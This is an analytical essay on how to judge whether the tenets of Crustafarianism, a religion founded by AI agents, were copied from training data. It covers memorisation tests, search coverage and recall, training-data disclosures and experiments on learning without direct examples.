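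A model can also train on a text and keep almost none of its wording. Cooper and colleagues took four books from the training data of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. They calculated the probability that the 70-billion-parameter version assigned to each stretch of 50 tokens after reading the 50 before it. The threshold for each earlier book was the highest probability for any stretch of the later one, which the model can't have seen. Stretches above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one stretch of *Killer Instinct* passed. An old blog post about diaries is probably more like *Killer Instinct*, since few other pages will have quoted it. The model could still have learned the post's ideas,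 which this measurement doesn't detect.

Both texts may instead draw on a common source. The word "crustafarian" is older than the church. Green's Dictionary of Slang defines it as a white person who deliberately adopts a Rastafarian lifestyle and image, and quotes a newspaper sentence about "students and crustafarians". The slang and the church's name are both puns on "Rastafarian", the first presumably by way of "crusty", British slang for a scruffy traveller, and the second by way of crustaceans. ForkLog traces the church's name to a lobster joke among users of the agent software. Two people can easily make the same pun, so the ratio is much lower than the word's rarity suggests. The entry is a precedent for the wording of the name, but not for the doctrine.

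Language models have their own stock of recurring words and ideas. The prompts that a model evolved in *Mind Viruses* repeatedly used words such as "nodes", "mirrors", "echoes" and "frequency". One of them, written to spread concern for the welfare of AI systems, contains the phrase "every truncation is a partial death". This is close to the church's "What is forgotten dies", although the experiment was not about the church. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because lost memory is an obvious subject for a prompt about AI welfare. Still, a model seems able to reach the idea that forgetting is a kind of death without any particular source.

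A searcher can measure this stock by collecting text from other models. Lu and colleagues did this for GPT-4, whose training data was partly private and newer than their web corpus. They had three open models continue 150,000 sentences, then searched the resulting text. They expected models trained on similar web text to repeat similar patterns. For a creed, a searcher could ask several unrelated models to write tenets for software agents. If "Memory is Sacred" comes up often, a single old document is unlikely to explain it.

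Finally, the phrase may come from post-training data. When OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one line of its working, the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the post-training data. With a closed model, a web search can't find such a source. If "Serve Without Subservience" came from the developer's examples, the search might find only an old pamphlet containing the phrase, which would look like the source because it was the only visible candidate.

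### Looser matches are weaker evidence

Loosening the definition of a match makes a hit more likely whether or not the agents copied anything. Both probabilities in the ratio move towards 1, so the ratio does too.

An older creed that matches a new one only in structure is almost no evidence that the agents copied the older one. Zhang and colleagues list Crustafarianism's parts as a theology in which consciousness moults, a sacred text made up of the five tenets, an eschatology (a doctrine of the last things) and a deity. Almost every religion has such parts. If the chance of finding an older creed with all four is 0.99 when the agents copied one and 0.98 when they didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, which raises a 50% probability of copying to only 50.3%.

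Claims lie in between, and much depends on how unusual the claim is. ForkLog quotes a verse from the church's canon that includes "I am only who I have written myself to be." Jean-Paul Sartre argued in a 1945 lecture that people are nothing but what they make of themselves. This is a fair match, but the default SOUL.md already told agents that they wake up fresh and persist through their files, so an agent could have written the verse without drawing on Sartre. An older text that equated consciousness with the passage a reader has in front of them would be a more telling find, because few people would think of saying that.

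Exact wording is the strictest level of match. A writer who borrows an idea usually rewords it, so even a true source might match word for word only one time in five. But if the probability of a chance match were 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.001, or 200. A strict search misses many sources, and the matches it finds are stronger evidence of borrowing.

### Precedents for the parts and for the whole

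Suppose a creed has five parts and the literature offers 20 versions of each. There are 3.2 million possible creeds (20⁵), but a library could contain every version of every part and only a few thousand of the combinations. Finding a precedent for each part of Crustafarianism therefore does not show that the whole creed has a precedent.

Lu and colleagues' measurements give some idea of how much of a text can be pieced together from other documents. For each text, they looked for the 50 documents that together matched as much of it as possible, counting exact and reworded stretches of at least five words. On average, 32.8% of the words in machine-written texts had no match, compared with 56.6% in human-written ones. A machine-written text can therefore have matches for about two-thirds of its words without resembling any one of the 50 documents.

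Anyone can also produce a new combination by choosing parts at random, so being the first to combine these parts is not much of an achievement by itself. It matters more whether the parts depend on one another, and in Crustafarianism they do to some extent. In ForkLog's summary, stored data is the shell, and Zhang and colleagues describe backups of SOUL.md as the religion's eschatology. Memory, moulting and survival therefore all concern the same files.

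A precedent for the combination would have to contain those connections. The British television comedy *Red Dwarf* is a partial precedent. In a 1989 episode, a robot believes in Silicon Heaven, where machines go when they die. But the machines there don't survive by keeping records, nothing moults, and people programmed the belief into robots to keep them obedient, which is the opposite of "Serve Without Subservience".

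### Whether filling in a template counts as reproduction

Some people would consider the search for precedents beside the point. New Humanist notes that language models train on human culture and that their makers built them to replicate human ideas, language and behaviour. On this view, an agent that sets out to found a religion produces prophets, scripture and tenets because texts about religions are full of them, then fills in the details from its context. The lack of an older lobster church would mean little, since only the details would be new.

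Some of the evidence from Moltbook is consistent with agents reusing a familiar form. *Let There Be Claws* describes religious posts that came with sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes within days, which would be quick for an unfamiliar form. It also reports a cluster of posts built on images of trees, soil and roots. If agents can use trees as readily as shells to talk about growth and identity, the image may be interchangeable.

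Human founders use templates too, though. The Book of Mormon, published in 1830, imitates the language of the King James Bible, and Pastafarianism parodies the standard parts of a religion. If using a template makes a creed a reproduction, then very few human creeds are new. A defender of the view can accept this, but "reproduction" then no longer distinguishes agents' creeds from human ones.

The church's creation story is useful for comparing the two views because its template is known. It follows the first chapter of Genesis but divides God's roles between a user, who gives the command, and the agent, which judges its own answer and separates the helpful from the hallucination. That division comes from the ordinary use of a chatbot, so the change is apt but small. The reproduction view explains this passage well.

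The template explains the tenets less well. "The Heartbeat is Prayer" has the form of a religious maxim, but its content depends on noticing that a software timer and a monastery bell serve a similar purpose. To test whether a model makes such comparisons by habit or because of something particular in one agent's context, a researcher could give many copies of the agent the same files with the lobster changed to an owl and ask each for a religion. If moulted feathers replaced the shell and the rest of the creed hardly changed, the template view would be right about most of Crustafarianism. If the tenets varied widely between runs, the template would explain the creed's form but not its particular tenets.

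In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander describes the whole site as a borderline case between AIs imitating a social network and something more. Whether the church is only imitation seems to depend on which part of it one looks at.

### What makes a hit stronger

Several rare features in one document are much better evidence than the same features in different documents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a corpus has a billion documents and each of two features occurs in 1 in 100,000 of them. Each feature then occurs in 10,000 documents, so a thorough search is certain to find both somewhere in the corpus. If the features are unrelated, the expected number of documents with both is only 0.1.

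The creation story shares a seven-word run with Genesis, which would be modest evidence alone. Both texts also go through the same events in the same order, which makes the evidence that the story draws on Genesis stronger. The two features aren't quite independent, because a writer imitating biblical style might produce both, but that writer would also be drawing on the Bible.

Finding the document in the model's own training data also helps, because it settles whether the model could have read it. A searcher can check this directly for an OLMo model. A high attribution score is further evidence if the method has succeeded on phrases with known sources. But some attribution methods favour documents that share wording with the output, so the score partly repeats the evidence from the match itself. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as though they were independent would overstate the case.

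### The continuation test

The remaining check is to give the model the opening of the suspected source and see whether it continues in the source's words. If it does, researchers call this extraction, and they use it to find out which texts a model has memorised. The test would go like this for the old essay on diaries.

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the essay, with "memory is sacred" in the second half.
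2. Give the model the first 50 tokens and nothing else.
3. Calculate the probability that it gives to the next 50. This means feeding in the real text, reading off the probability of each token in turn and multiplying them, so the model never has to generate the passage.
4. Do the same for similar essays about diaries that appeared after the model's training data ended.
5. Conclude that the model memorised the passage only if its probability is higher than nearly all of theirs.

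The fourth step is essential because capable models can predict a lot of text they have never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it always choose the most probable next token.

| Length of the continuation | Reproduced exactly, passages in the training data | False alarms, passages not in it | Ratio | Even odds become |
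|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 | 95% |

The ratios and the last column follow from the published rates. The ratio for 50 tokens is, if anything, too low, because the false alarms came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

These ratios are evidence about whether the passage was in the training data and left a trace in the model. They don't show that the agent used that trace when it wrote the tenet. A model that can recite the essay on diaries might still have composed "Memory is Sacred" from SOUL.md and general knowledge of sermons.

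### Where the continuation test fails

Failing the test is very weak evidence that a passage was not in the training data. OLMo 2 reproduced fewer than 1% of the 50-token endings it had trained on, so a failure lowers a 50% probability that the model trained on the passage to only 49.8%. Calculating probabilities, as in the third step, is more sensitive than looking for exact copies, but it still misses most of the training data. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, it identified 2.64% of the 50-token endings, after subtracting the share expected from false alarms.

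Short passages cause the opposite problem, because they can match by coincidence. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models with some further training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. That paper counted every run of five or more matching words, across about 100 times as much generated text as there was in the book. Cooper objects that a run such as "two cups on the table" can easily be a coincidence, but accepts the paper's runs of hundreds of words as genuine. All five of the church's tenets are shorter than five words, so the test can work on a passage that contains a tenet but not on the tenet alone.

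The prompt can also give the answer away. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, each prompt included a detailed summary of the passage the model was supposed to recall. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 to repeat passages back. It did so equally often whether or not the passages were in its training data, so its success was not evidence of memory. They also used a method that searches for a prompt that will produce a given sentence. It worked on a famous saying of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Anyone testing a creed should therefore keep SOUL.md, the tenets and any description of the church out of the prompt.

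Good controls may not exist. The King James Bible will have no new chapters, so a tester has to use looser comparisons, such as recent prose in a biblical style. Recent religious writing also quotes old scripture, which the model may have memorized. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem when they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because the later novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They removed the quotations before setting the threshold. Otherwise, text from *The Hunger Games* would have passed the threshold only if the model had memorized it better than "The Raven".

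The test is hardest to run on the models behind most agents. A tester who can't see a model's probabilities has to request the continuation repeatedly and hope that it appears. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues calculate that 100,000 attempts per passage would reproduce passages covering 12.3% of the book, although 68.5% of it shows signs of memorisation. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper adds that models trained to behave like chatbots tend not to emit training text under the standard procedures. Where a developer has released the version from before post-training, as Ai2 has for OLMo, that version is the better one to test.

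An agent also always has other text in its context, which could make it more or less likely to reproduce a memorised passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scores the same opening and 32-token ending twice, once alone and once with another document in front. A researcher could do this with the essay on diaries, using the agent's saved context as the document in front, after removing any copy of the passage or the creed. If the probability of the essay's wording fell sharply, the essay would be a poor candidate for the source of the tenet, even though the model had memorised the essay.

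## What a missing precedent shows

If a search for "Serve Without Subservience" finds nothing, the phrase may be new to the model. But the model may have trained on a page containing it that the searched corpus lacks, or the search may have missed the page. An empty result is weak evidence that the phrase is new unless both of these failures are unlikely.

### How far a miss should move a belief

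Coverage is the probability that a document in the model's training set is also in the corpus being searched. Recall is the probability that a search finds a precedent that is in the searched corpus. If the training data contain one precedent, the search finds it only when the corpus has the document and the search recognises it, so

$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{precedent})=1-\text{coverage}\times\text{recall}.$$

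Suppose, with made-up numbers, that coverage is 0.5 and recall is 0.3. If a precedent exists, the search misses it 85% of the time. If none exists, chance matches and misjudgements might still produce a false hit in 5% of searches, so 95% come back empty. After an empty search, someone who began with even odds should give "no precedent" a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%, three points higher than before.

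Now suppose the index holds the model's full training set and recall is 0.9. The search misses a precedent 10% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

| Coverage | Recall | Chance of missing a precedent | "No precedent" after a miss, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 85% | 53% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 58% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 63% | 16% |
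| 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 51% |

Raising only one of the two numbers doesn't help much. The last column is probably the realistic one for a three-word slogan, since most short slogans have an older copy somewhere. In that column, even the best search only brings the belief to about even odds.

The 90% applies only to wording. A count in a complete index finds nearly every copy of a phrase, so a recall of 0.9 is plausible for exact words once the searcher has tried the likely spellings. No search comes close to that recall for claims. If a search finds three in ten of the older texts that make the same point in other words, a complete index gives 58%, as in the second row. A failed search can therefore be good evidence that nobody in the training data wrote a particular sentence, but it is hardly any evidence that nobody had the idea.

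The calculation also assumes that only one precedent exists. If ten unrelated pages contain the claim, the chance of missing all of them is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, even with the poor search in the first row. A miss is therefore better evidence against a common idea than against a rare one. This doesn't hold when the search would miss all the pages for the same reason. If they are all in books that the corpus lacks, or all use vocabulary that the queries don't cover, the search is as likely to miss all ten as to miss one.

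The test with reworded passages, suggested earlier for embedding search, estimates recall. It is much harder to estimate how much of a closed training set the open corpus covers. One rough method is to collect passages that the closed model can recite and count how many are in the open corpus. This will overstate coverage, because models mostly recite text that many pages repeat, and any large corpus is likely to contain such text.

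### What open corpora leave out

| Missing from most open corpora | A precedent that a search could miss as a result |
|---|---|
| Licensed books and other books in copyright | A novel about a religion for machines |
| Private data, such as archives a developer has bought or users' conversations | A chat in which somebody asked an assistant to invent a faith for robots |
| Text that other models wrote for training | A model's story in which an AI treats its memory as holy |
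| Post-training data | Examples in which an assistant describes itself as a partner and not a servant |
| Languages other than English | A Spanish sermon containing "La memoria es sagrada" |
| Later crawls | A blog post from late 2025 about agents and their memory files |

Some of these gaps are smaller than others. The largest public index runs to July 2025, only a few months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The indexes for OLMo models include post-training data, but only OLMo's, and other developers' may be quite different.

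Coverage is also probably lower for the likely sources of an agent creed than for web pages in general, because most text about AI agents is recent, and text in which an assistant discusses its own role is concentrated in post-training data. If coverage were 0.2 and recall were 0.3, failing to find a precedent would raise the probability that none exists from 50% to only about 51.5%.

In their work on the originality of machine text, Lu and colleagues warn that closed models such as ChatGPT may score as somewhat more original than they are, because the searched corpus lacks the private data that companies add to public web text.

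### What developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". The Commission asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers list their main collections, such as large databases, and describe their other sources in a narrative.

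The form collects only coarse information. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that compares the published summaries, records each summary's size bands by type of data (text, images, audio and video), the date when the developer stopped acquiring data, and a yes or no for each category of source. No central registry exists, so each provider publishes its own summary in its own format.

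For months the largest developers published very little. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported no meaningful training data summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models, though OpenAI and Google had included very brief descriptions of training data in the documents accompanying their models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* likewise found nothing to assess from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

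That changed in the summer of 2026, as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September. The Astra summary's disclosures on the types and quantities of data also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so a searcher can't use it to tell one release from the next. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers should revise a summary every six months if they have trained the model on enough new data to require an update, or sooner if the change is significant.

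The most systematic check is *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. None of the 39 summaries mentions the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Many of those lawsuits concern books, which are also one of the largest gaps in open corpora. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that OpenAI might not need to publish a separate one if Luna is the base for Sol. Its running scorecard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 as still under evaluation.

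A summary of this kind describes collections but doesn't contain them, so nobody can search it for "Memory is Sacred". It can improve an estimate of coverage. If a provider names a public dataset, a searcher can search that dataset and know that the model's developer used it. The size band can set a ceiling on coverage. If a summary put a model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, a searched corpus of 4.6 trillion could hold less than 46% of it, even if every document in the corpus were also in the training set. The acquisition date can rule out pages published after it.

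The summary matters least where the training data are public. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) filed a summary for its model Apertus 1.5 in July, but the Apertus project also releases training data that people can search directly.

### A stand-in for GPT-4's training data

Lu and colleagues had three open models continue 150,000 random web sentences and used the continuations as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. RedPajama ends two years before that data does, so searching RedPajama instead would have made GPT-4 look much more original than it was.

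The three models were the chat versions of Gemma, Llama 3 and Mixtral. When only exact matches were counted, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 for originality. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 still learned common patterns from its private data and tends to repeat the same patterns as other models.

The substitute is reasonable for measuring how much GPT-4 writes like other models, but it is a poor replacement for GPT-4's training data. All four models had been post-trained as assistants, so a shared phrase may reflect a shared chat style rather than a shared source. The comparison also favours the human writers, since a corpus of machine text will match machine text more often. One could test the method by building the same kind of substitute for OLMo, whose training data are public, and checking whether it ranks texts as the real corpus does.

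The stand-in is even weaker evidence that a precedent is missing. If GPT-4 took a line from an obscure pamphlet, three other models are unlikely to reproduce it while continuing random web sentences. The collection is also small. If each model wrote 500 tokens per sentence (a made-up length), the total would be 225 million tokens, about one six-thousandth of RedPajama. It covers almost no rare sources, so finding no match there barely changes the odds that a precedent exists.

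Prompting other models thousands of times could show whether they commonly produce a creed's tenets, provided the prompts were about agents, memory and religion instead of random subjects. If no other model ever wrote "Context is Consciousness", the tenet would probably not be one that models commonly produce, and there would be more reason to look for its source in the founding agent's context.

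### Learning a pattern with no direct example

Even a perfect search of the full training data can fail to find a precedent for something the model learned from that data. Linguists have shown this by removing a grammatical pattern from a corpus, training a model on the rest and finding that the model can still learn the pattern.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words and trained models with and without them. A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70%, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases passed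 47%.

The researchers' filter may have missed some examples, since it caught 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. To test whether a few hundred missed examples could teach a model a pattern, they planted 300 phrases with the words in a wrong order. The results hardly changed.

The models' knowledge came at least partly from related phrases, such as "a few days", which also puts "a" before a plural, and "five miles is a long way", which treats a plural as a single quantity. When the researchers removed such phrases as well, the models gave the correct test phrases lower scores. Removing a large amount of random text had less effect. In another version, the researchers replaced the original phrases with scrambled ones such as "ninety whopping a pages", and models trained on those passed only 37% of the tests for the scrambled order. The models learned less from many direct examples with few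 related phrases than from related phrases with no direct examples.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, did the same for 15 patterns. For one of them, they removed every sentence whose subject has a prepositional phrase attached, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", and tested whether models still preferred "doesn't" to "don't". They trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. On tests of the missing patterns, where guessing would give 50%, the Transformers averaged 68.8%, which was 4.62 points below those trained on the full corpus. The LSTMs lost 5.41 points on average. Some losses were well above average. Without the "sketch of lights" sentences, LSTMs fell by 23 points and Transformers by 8.

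Similarly, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect from removing direct examples, and the models appeared to do better without them on some patterns.

### The contrary result

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences instead of removing them. They inserted invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, up to 100 times each, and tested seven kinds of grammatical knowledge. Three kinds of sentence could give a model evidence that an invented word (here "wug") is feminine.

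| Evidence | Example in training | Result on choosing "wug has devoted herself" and similar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The test sentence itself | "wug has devoted herself" | Models generally learned, at different speeds |
| The same structure, other words | "wug is painting herself" | Models learned in about half of the seven cases |
| Another structure | "wug judges her work" | Models mostly failed to learn |

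For verbs that need an object, accuracy fell as the number of example sentences with a different structure rose, perhaps because the models had learned which words tend to come next rather than what kind of verb each verb was.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much indirect evidence the models had. Misra and Mahowald's models had tens of thousands of related phrases to learn from, while Oba and colleagues' models had at most 100 sentences about each new word. The form of the new words also mattered. When Oba and colleagues replaced their artificial tags with pronounceable made-up words that took a normal plural "s", the models scored between 81% and 91% on three kinds of agreement before seeing any example. Because the words looked like English, the models could apply what they had learned about plurals.

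Sindlinger and colleagues raise another possibility, that the filtered corpora still contained word combinations that kept accuracy modestly above chance. When they retrained models after removing the relevant sentences from the two largest corpora, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four grammatical patterns. On words like "anymore", which need a negative, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. Patil and colleagues had removed such words only from particular kinds of sentence. A model seems able to do without direct examples if closely related ones remain, but much less so if the filter removes those too.

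Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those relatives without guessing what they would be. They used influence functions to rank every training sentence by how much it supported each of Patil and colleagues' 15 patterns, discarded the direct examples, and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences. After retraining, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 points.

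The influential sentences would have been hard to find by searching for shared words, since their BM25 similarity to the test sentences was only 15% to 33% higher than that of random sentences. But they met part of the pattern's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. In the five cases with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those did less damage than removing the indirect ones. The models were small, however, and the biggest losses were on patterns they had not learned well to begin with.

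### From grammar to ideas

A model could write "The Heartbeat is Prayer" even if the phrase never appeared in its training data. Monastic writing describes work as a form of prayer, devotional writing does the same for breathing, and software manuals explain heartbeats as regular signals. These could help a model produce the tenet in the same way that "a few days" helps it learn "a beautiful five days". A search that found no precedent would then be correct, but the tenet would still depend heavily on the training data.

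Someone who finds no source also can't assume that the tenet must be in the data somewhere, because in the same studies models learned patterns after researchers removed the examples of them.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ideas. In the grammar tests, models chose between sentences that somebody else had written, whereas an agent founding a religion has to produce its tenet unaided. Grammatical patterns also have huge numbers of related patterns, while an unusual idea may have only a handful of related ideas. The result from Oba and colleagues suggests that a handful of indirect hints is often not enough, at least for a small model. If a search for "Context is Consciousness" turned up only three loosely related forum posts, it would be a stretch to say that the model had put the idea together from them.

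Facts are closer to ideas than grammar is, and they were harder to remove. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell by only 3.7 points on one corpus and 3.2 on another. This may be partly because names take many forms and the filter missed some of them. The models could also eliminate wrong answers, since the test was multiple-choice.

Researchers could run a direct experiment on ideas by removing every passage that treats a routine as prayer, training a model on the rest and asking its agents for creeds. The filter would have to catch nearly every passage that makes the claim, and no current search can do that. Misra and Mahowald's control offers a way around this problem. Researchers could plant a few hundred passages making an odd claim, such as that doors are holy, and check whether the model picks it up. If it doesn't, a few hundred overlooked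 passages about prayer probably didn't teach the model to treat a routine as prayer either.

### Running the agents on a searchable model

The strongest practical design is to test whole groups of OLMo agents against their model's full index, extending the earlier proposal to test one agent. Researchers can then search all of the model's training data (a coverage of 1) and record everything the agents read, which they cannot do when searching for the sources of a Moltbook creed.

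1. Set up a private forum whose only members are agents running on the model, with no web access and no human owners. Save every file, post and instruction that each agent receives.
2. Run many separate forums. Give some of them OpenClaw's default files and others a bare instruction to talk, and never mention religion in half of them.
3. Choose the tenets to trace by a rule fixed beforehand, such as every tenet that at least five agents repeat.
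4. Search the saved context first, then look up the exact wording in the full index, then search for the claim and the structure.
5. Measure recall at each level by having people turn passages from the training data into tenets and counting how many the search traces back.

The fifth step makes it possible to estimate how many tenets are new. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 150 tenets have no exact match in the context or the index, a search for claims finds precedents for 90 of them, and the recall test gives 0.75. Then about 120 of the 150 probably have a precedent (90 ÷ 0.75), and about 30 don't. The search found nothing for 60 tenets, so about half of those misses are failures of the search. The method doesn't identify which tenets are new, and it would need a correction for false hits.

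The forums also show the conditions under which agents produce a religion. If creeds appeared only when agents had OpenClaw's files, the files would be a more promising explanation than the training data. If creeds appeared when agents had only a bare instruction, the training data, including the post-training examples, would have to account for more of them.

The result may not hold for Claude or another closed, more capable model. Such a model has different training data and different post-training, and post-training shapes how a model talks about itself, the subject of most of the tenets.

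A more capable model could produce a larger or smaller share of tenets without a precedent. It may need fewer hints to reach an idea that nobody wrote down, but it may also memorise more of what people did write. On phrases like "a beautiful five days", Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters passed 83% of the tests, against about 70% for Misra and Mahowald's small models. It was also trained on far more text, so its higher score could come from better generalisation or from more examples. Repeating the experiment on open models of several sizes would show whether the share of tenets without a precedent rises or falls with size, but extending that trend to a model several times larger would still be a guess.

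A weaker model can also fail to build up a scripture for reasons such as losing track of the conversation after an hour, and that failure would be weak evidence about where Crustafarianism came from.

A positive result would carry over to Claude better than a negative one. If OLMo agents with the default files wrote "Memory is Sacred" and the full index contained no copy of the phrase, they would have composed it without a verbatim source. A more capable model could presumably do the same, so Claude could have written the phrase without having read it, though it may have read it somewhere.
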